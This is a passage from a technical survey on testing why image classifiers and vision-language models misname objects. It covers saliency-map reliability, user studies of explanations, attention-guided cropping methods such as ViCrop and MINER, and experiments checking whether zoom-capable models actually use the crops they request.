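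Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many queries a guarantee would take. Suppose that a model's output never changes faster than L times the change in its input. To find out whether the output depends on one feature, someone can try n random values within a range δ. If the smallest change in output that matters is ε, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

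With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can get this guarantee for a region of thousands of pixels. Covering the whole region takes only one query. It usually settles whether that region matters in that picture with that filler, but it doesn't settle anything more general.

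Missing the cue does more harm than highlighting an irrelevant region, which wastes only one of the engineer's tests. If the map misses the cue, every crop drawn from it may miss the cue too, and the engineer may settle on a less important region that happens to change the label. Testing some crops from a fixed grid, chosen without the map, can reveal a cue the map missed.

### The same faults, shown to people

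A person still has to notice what the map marks and draw the right conclusion. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault, compared the maps from 15 methods, and then showed some of the maps to people.

The researchers first tested whether the maps could reveal a misleading background. They pasted birds onto sky and dogs onto bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. Given only the empty backgrounds, it predicted the matching animal 97% of the time. When they compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the background, 13 methods had a structural similarity between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 when compared with their own maps of the empty background, but those high scores mainly show that adding the animal barely changed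 the map.

Zhou and colleagues dispute the ideal map. They trained a model on the same pictures and found that it was highly accurate when shown only the animals, only the backgrounds, or both. Either the animal or the background was therefore enough to predict the label, so a map that marked some of the dog could be correct.

The maps were less useful for the other faults:

- **Wrong training labels.** Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared maps for the same training picture from a network that had learned its correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99.
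- **Lost weights.** They reset the layers of a trained VGG-16 to random values, starting from the top. The maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed when the higher layers lost their training. Those layers combine features into classes, so such maps are a poor guide to why a network preferred one class to another.
- **Unfamiliar pictures.** They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on something else. Input gradients from a network trained on handwritten digits had a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation between their pixel values was only 0.001. Two maps can look alike and still rank the pixels in unrelated orders, and a crop drawn around the top-ranked pixels depends on the order.

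In the user study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog breed classifiers. They saw pictures of four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of map. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows median ratings.

| Model | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
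|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People also rejected a model whose top layer was no longer trained, and a model tested on breeds it hadn't been trained on. To explain why they rejected these two models and the one trained on wrong labels, they mostly cited the predicted labels and rarely the maps.

The misleading background was the exception. Most participants noticed the symptom, reporting that the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. But their ratings varied more widely than for the other faults, and some people still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same as for the sound model.

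The participants may have relied on labels because they could recognise the dogs themselves. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear what people would do in a task they know nothing about. The question they were asked also differs from that of a crop test, where the engineer already knows the label is wrong and wants to know why. A study by Shen and Huang from the same year is a closer match. It had people guess the incorrect labels that a model had predicted. Adebayo and colleagues count it among the studies that cast doubt on whether maps help people debug errors.

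According to the 2020 paper, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new pictures. This agrees with the study by Shitole and colleagues, in which students using Grad-CAM maps guessed at close to chance. The 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports that Nguyen and colleagues found maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures.

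### When maps did help

The 2022 study repeated the quality-testing task with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, SmoothGrad maps, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a user-defined concept, such as a hospital tag.

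People who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, whether or not they knew about the cues. With SmoothGrad maps, the median fell to 3 in both groups, compared with 4 for a sound model. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty model. Only people who knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV gave them a score for a named cue, so they did not have to recognise the cue in a pattern of bright pixels.

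Adebayo and colleagues conclude from their experiments with planted cues that a map can confirm that a model relies on a cue if the cue is visible, the user already suspects it, the picture contains it, and the map is for the class that the cue goes with. Surgical ink on skin images met these conditions, though Winkler and colleagues still needed matched photographs to show how much harm it did. When a model mislabels an image, the fourth condition favours the map for the class it wrongly predicted. The high scores for models that ignored the tag are a reason to follow even that map with a test.

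Explanations can also contain information that people fail to use. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations contain usable information by training a second model, the agent, on exactly what a human participant would see. If the agent can't learn the answer, the explanation probably doesn't contain it in a usable form. The following experiments used tables of numbers, so they are only indirect evidence about images.

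In one experiment, an agent and human participants tried to detect whether someone had filled in missing ages in the training data with the average age. The agent was right 63% of the time with SHAP values for one person, and always right with values for 1,000 people. With 1,000 predictions and no explanations, it was right 67% of the time. Human participants were right 67% of the time when they saw the 1,000 SHAP values as a chart, compared with 41% when they saw only predictions. The explanations helped both, but people used only part of the information. The agent's lower accuracy with one person's values also suggests that maps for many errors may reveal a fault that one map cannot.

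In another experiment, the task was to predict whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. This is close to the question in the impossibility theorem, and the results are consistent with the theorem.

| Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

SHAP was nearly useless here, although it had worked perfectly for the agent in the missing-age task, where LIME reached only 76%. A map that works for one kind of fault may therefore fail for another, so its general reputation is a weak reason to choose it.

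Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that is certain to use a known feature and check whether their chosen method highlights it. An engineer can test the whole crop procedure the same way. If the suspected fault is a watermark, the engineer can plant a similar one in some training pictures, train a copy of the classifier on them, and give its errors to a colleague who doesn't know about the watermark. If the colleague finds it in only 3 of 20 errors, failing to find a watermark in the real model's errors is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

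## Does the method work on vision-language models?

Vision-language models take text as well as images. Some, such as CLIP, only match images with text. The models behind chat assistants turn the image into tokens, process them together with a question and write an answer. Both kinds mistake one object for another, and a closer crop often corrects the mistake, but the new answer is harder to interpret than a classifier's new label.

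An engineer picks a classifier's target class from a fixed list, but for a model that writes answers, the target class is a piece of text that largely depends on the question. A saliency map can use the probability of the answer's first token in place of a class score. If the model answers "killer whale" for a photo of a great white shark, the first token of "killer whale" gives the map for the wrong class, and the first token of "great white shark" gives the map for the true class. The probability of the whole name is safer, though, because names such as "great white shark" and "great grey owl" may share a first token. The question should also stay the same in every run, because a question like "Is there a killer whale?" suggests an answer, unlike "What animal is this?"

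When a model answers in free text, it is less clear what counts as an error. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) asked the model BLIP-2 what type of bird was in a photograph. It answered "white" for the full photograph, and the probability of "egret" rose as they zoomed in. The bird was white, so the first answer was true but too vague. An engineer should decide beforehand which answers to accept.

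The model can also be given the full image alongside the crop. This avoids the loss of context that hurt AttCrop, but it changes what the test measures. When a crop of the shark is added to the full shark photograph, the seal and the boat remain visible. A change from "killer whale" to "great white shark" would show that adding the crop helped, but not that the shark region is sufficient or that the seal and boat had interfered. Testing whether the shark region is sufficient still requires running the crop alone.

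### Cropping with the model's own attention

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether an answer's small size in the image causes errors. They took 4,370 questions about text in photographs and marked the region containing each answer. They then asked each question twice, once with the full image alone and once with an enlarged crop of that region added. In the table, small answers cover less than 0.5% of the image and large ones at least 5%.

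| Model | Small, full image | Small, crop added | Large, full image | Large, crop added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 21.79% | 69.60% | 45.30% | 53.39% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38% | 69.95% | 50.65% | 56.96% |
| GPT-4o | 65.76% | 75.63% | 69.17% | 71.72% |

The crop helped much more when the answer was in small text. With the crop, all three models did better on small text than on large text, so the questions about small text were probably not harder in other ways. But the crop also shows the model where the answer is, since a photograph of a street may contain dozens of words and the crop singles out the one that matters.

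To distinguish failures to find the text from failures to read it, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' attention inside the marked box with the average for all boxes of the same size. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of four models, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. They concluded that the models tend to find the right place but cannot make out the detail. This evidence is suggestive, but a ratio above 1 shows only that the marked box received more attention than average, and other regions may have received just as much.

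Their cropping method, ViCrop, uses this attention in place of a marked box:

1. Record the attention A(x, q) that the model pays to each part of image x when it begins to answer question q.
2. Divide it by the attention for a generic instruction q′, "Write a general description of the image." This gives A_rel = A(x, q) / A(x, q′), which plays down parts that attract attention whatever the question.
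3. Slide windows of several sizes over the map and find the position where each collects the most attention. Choose the window whose total most exceeds the average for neighbouring positions.
4. Enlarge that part of the image, add it after the full image and ask the question again.

One variant multiplies the attention by positive gradients of the answer's log probability, and another uses the input gradient. The table gives results for the relative-attention version.

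| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | With crop | InstructBLIP | With crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 47.80% | 55.17% | 33.48% | 45.44% |
| V* (small details in large photographs) | 42.41% | 62.30% | 35.60% | 42.41% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 85.27% | 87.25% | 84.89% | 86.64% |
| GQA (general questions) | 60.48% | 60.97% | 49.41% | 49.75% |

On the other three benchmarks, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 3.7 points. Gains were modest on POPE, the benchmark closest to a test of object recognition. For LLaVA-1.5, cropping reduced the number of errors by about 13%.

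Zhang and colleagues got most of LLaVA-1.5's large gain on V* by dividing each photograph into blocks and computing a map for each block. Without this step, accuracy rose only to 47.64%. They added it because the model shrinks the photographs from an average width of 2,246 pixels to 336. An object 50 pixels wide ends up about 7 pixels wide, and a map computed from the shrunken picture may miss it. Computing maps in blocks may also be worth doing when debugging errors on high-resolution photographs.

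Zhang and colleagues tried crops chosen by separate models, including CLIP and Segment Anything, but don't report a comparison with random crops. On TextVQA, the best of the separate-model methods raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 7.4 points for crops chosen using LLaVA-1.5's own relative attention. For InstructBLIP, the gains were 6.1 and 12.0 points. The choice of region therefore mattered for both models, but InstructBLIP got about half of the benefit from crops chosen without its own attention.

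These models are old by 2026 standards. On LLaVA-NeXT, a successor that accepts higher resolutions, the crop added only 3.5 points on TextVQA and 3.7 on V*.

### Five fixed crops for CLIP and SigLIP

Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues (2026), in *MINER*, found that attention was a poor guide to crops for CLIP-like models. Their task is retrieval: given a caption that names one small object, find the matching photograph in a collection. They left CLIP and two versions of SigLIP, a similar model, unchanged. For each photograph, they cut five crops at the centre and corners, each 60% as wide and as high as the original, and combined two scores:

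S = 0.6 s_full + 0.4 s_crop

Here s_full measures how well the caption matches the full photograph, and s_crop is the best match among the five crops. MINER also corrects for photographs that match too many captions. The table shows results for SigLIP 2 with that correction in every row, so the differences between rows come from the crops alone.

| Crops added | Correct photograph ranked first |
|---|---|
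| None | 50.29% |
| Five at random | 51.06% |
| Five at peaks of attention | 51.40% |
| Nine in a grid | 51.96% |
| Five at the centre and corners | 52.36% |

In MINER, attention-placed crops beat random ones by only 0.34 points and did worse than fixed crops. MINER prepares its crops before anyone enters a caption, so the attention map marks what is prominent in the photograph rather than what the caption names. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the results for LLaVA-1.5.

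Retrieval also differs from naming an object. The closest result comes from the reverse of retrieval, choosing the right caption for a photograph. MINER's crops raised scores on this task by 1.2 to 2.3 points for the photographs with small objects, but on ordinary collections the effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.5.

The crops are large, which may suit CLIP because it did poorly with tight crops. However, they enlarge objects by only two thirds. For objects covering less than 0.1% of the photograph, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

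Alquwayfili and colleagues then checked whether the named object was responsible for the improvement. They took 365 captions for which the crops had moved the correct photograph into first place, covered the object with grey and ran the search again. The photograph lost first place in 53% of cases, compared with 16% when they covered a random region of the same size. The object clearly mattered, but the mask changed the full photograph as well as the crops, so the test doesn't show which of the two the evidence came from.

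### Models that request their own crops

Some newer models choose where to zoom. Such a model writes some reasoning and gives the coordinates of a region. A program returns an enlarged crop, and the model either requests another or answers. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) classifies cropping as a tool for examining details that a single view might miss. A crop request also resembles an explanation, because it specifies a region just before the answer.

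*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) found that a right answer after a crop is weak evidence that the crop helped. DeepEyes requested a crop for every question in V*, yet it scored 81.8% with cropping and 83.8% without it. Two other models, PixelReasoner and CodeV, gained 2.6 and 2.9 points from cropping. V* has only 191 questions, so each difference is about four to six questions.

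DeepEyes often settled on an answer before it received a crop, and the crop rarely changed that answer. In 88.0% of cases, its reasoning stated or implied an answer before the first crop arrived, and 95.2% of those answers matched the final one. In one example, it wrote that a cart was green and chose "green" before zooming in.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the share of each model's attention that went to the first crop while the model generated its next response. The share was 0.7% for DeepEyes, 1.1% for CodeV, 6.0% for PixelReasoner and 7.7% for FaithTwI, their own model. They suggest that FaithTwI relies more on the crop.

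Attention shares are weak evidence of this. A crop with more tokens can get a larger share simply because it is longer. Averaging over all layers and attention heads can hide a single head that carries the relevant detail. The first few words of a response may also pick up information from the crop, and later words may then attend to those words instead of the crop. And a large share doesn't show whether the crop changed the answer. ViCrop divides the attention for the question by the attention for a generic instruction because models sometimes attend strongly to tokens that have nothing to do with the question.

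### Replacing the crop

A stronger test is to replace the crop and see whether the response changes. Zhao and colleagues kept everything up to the model's first request for a crop, then returned a crop centred on the object in question, a random crop without it, or a plain grey or black image. They used another language model to label whether the next response stated that the object was visible. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 95.6% of the replaced images the annotators checked.

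| Model | Attention to first crop | Reported object in random crop | Reported object in black image | Denied object in correct crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.7% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| CodeV | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| PixelReasoner | 6.0% | 56.9% | 95.1% | 2.3% |
| FaithTwI | 7.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

PixelReasoner had an attention share close to FaithTwI's but reported the object in nearly every black image. CodeV rarely reported an object that was absent, but mostly because it classified objects as absent whether or not they were there. An engineer who tested only irrelevant crops would have missed this, so the test needs correct crops as well.

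FaithTwI had an advantage because its training examples taught it to state whether the object was visible in each crop, and some showed how to recover from a bad zoom. A version trained without those examples reported the object in 96.3% of random crops but answered 88.0% of V* questions correctly, compared with 90.1% for the full model. A model can therefore answer most questions correctly and still describe crops falsely.

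FaithTwI does benefit from zooming. For its training, Zhao and colleagues chose questions that the model answered more accurately when given the right crop. On HR-Bench 8K, a set of questions about very large images, FaithTwI scored 77.3% with cropping and 71.5% without.

The table describes only the first response after a crop. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on final answers by replacing every crop a model requested with a random one of the same shape. Accuracy on V* changed as follows:

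| Model | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| PixelReasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% |

The first three models lost little accuracy when given the wrong crops. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B evidently responded to what the crops contained, but their losses overstate how much. They often detected that a crop didn't match the request and requested another until they reached the limit. Mini-o3 reached it in 84.8% of its runs. Forcing an answer at the limit recovered part of the loss, but accuracy stayed well below normal.

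Replacing one crop at a time avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues stopped the model after a crop and read the probabilities of the multiple-choice options. Let g be the probability of the true option minus that of the strongest wrong one. The effect of the crop's content is then

V = g_real − g_random

where the two values follow the same text and the same request, and only the returned crop differs. For DeepEyes, the requested crop raised g by an average of 0.412 and a random crop raised it by 0.359. About 87% of the apparent benefit therefore came without the right crop. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the benefit came from the crop's content. Even so, 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's requests came when g was already above 0.95 and a crop could hardly help.

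Wang and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy gained from cropping to the minority of runs in which a crop was informative and the model stopped at a sensible point. The gain is concentrated in these runs partly because the researchers counted a crop as informative only if it moved the model towards the true answer.

### Controls for a second look

The main precautions for classifiers still apply, including random crops, masks and a count of the correct answers that become wrong after cropping. But querying a vision-language model again with a crop gives it another attempt and more pixels, and either could change the answer. The following runs separate these effects when a model misnames an object.

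| Input, with the same question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Full image, asked several times | Whether the answer varies by chance |
| Full image, with a request to look again | Whether a second attempt is enough |
| Full image shown twice | Whether extra image tokens are enough |
| Full image and a random crop from the original file | Whether extra detail from elsewhere is enough |
| Full image and the chosen crop, cut from the shrunken input | Whether pointing and enlargement are enough without new detail |
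| Full image and the chosen crop from the original file | The result to explain |
| Chosen crop alone | Whether the region is sufficient |

If a request to look again corrects the answer as often as the chosen crop does, there is little reason to credit the crop.

When a model requests its own crops, the engineer should keep the text before the request fixed and replace only the returned image. This requires control over the cropping tool, and measuring V also requires the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini provide neither. With such models, an engineer can still supply crops as input images and compare the answers over repeated runs.
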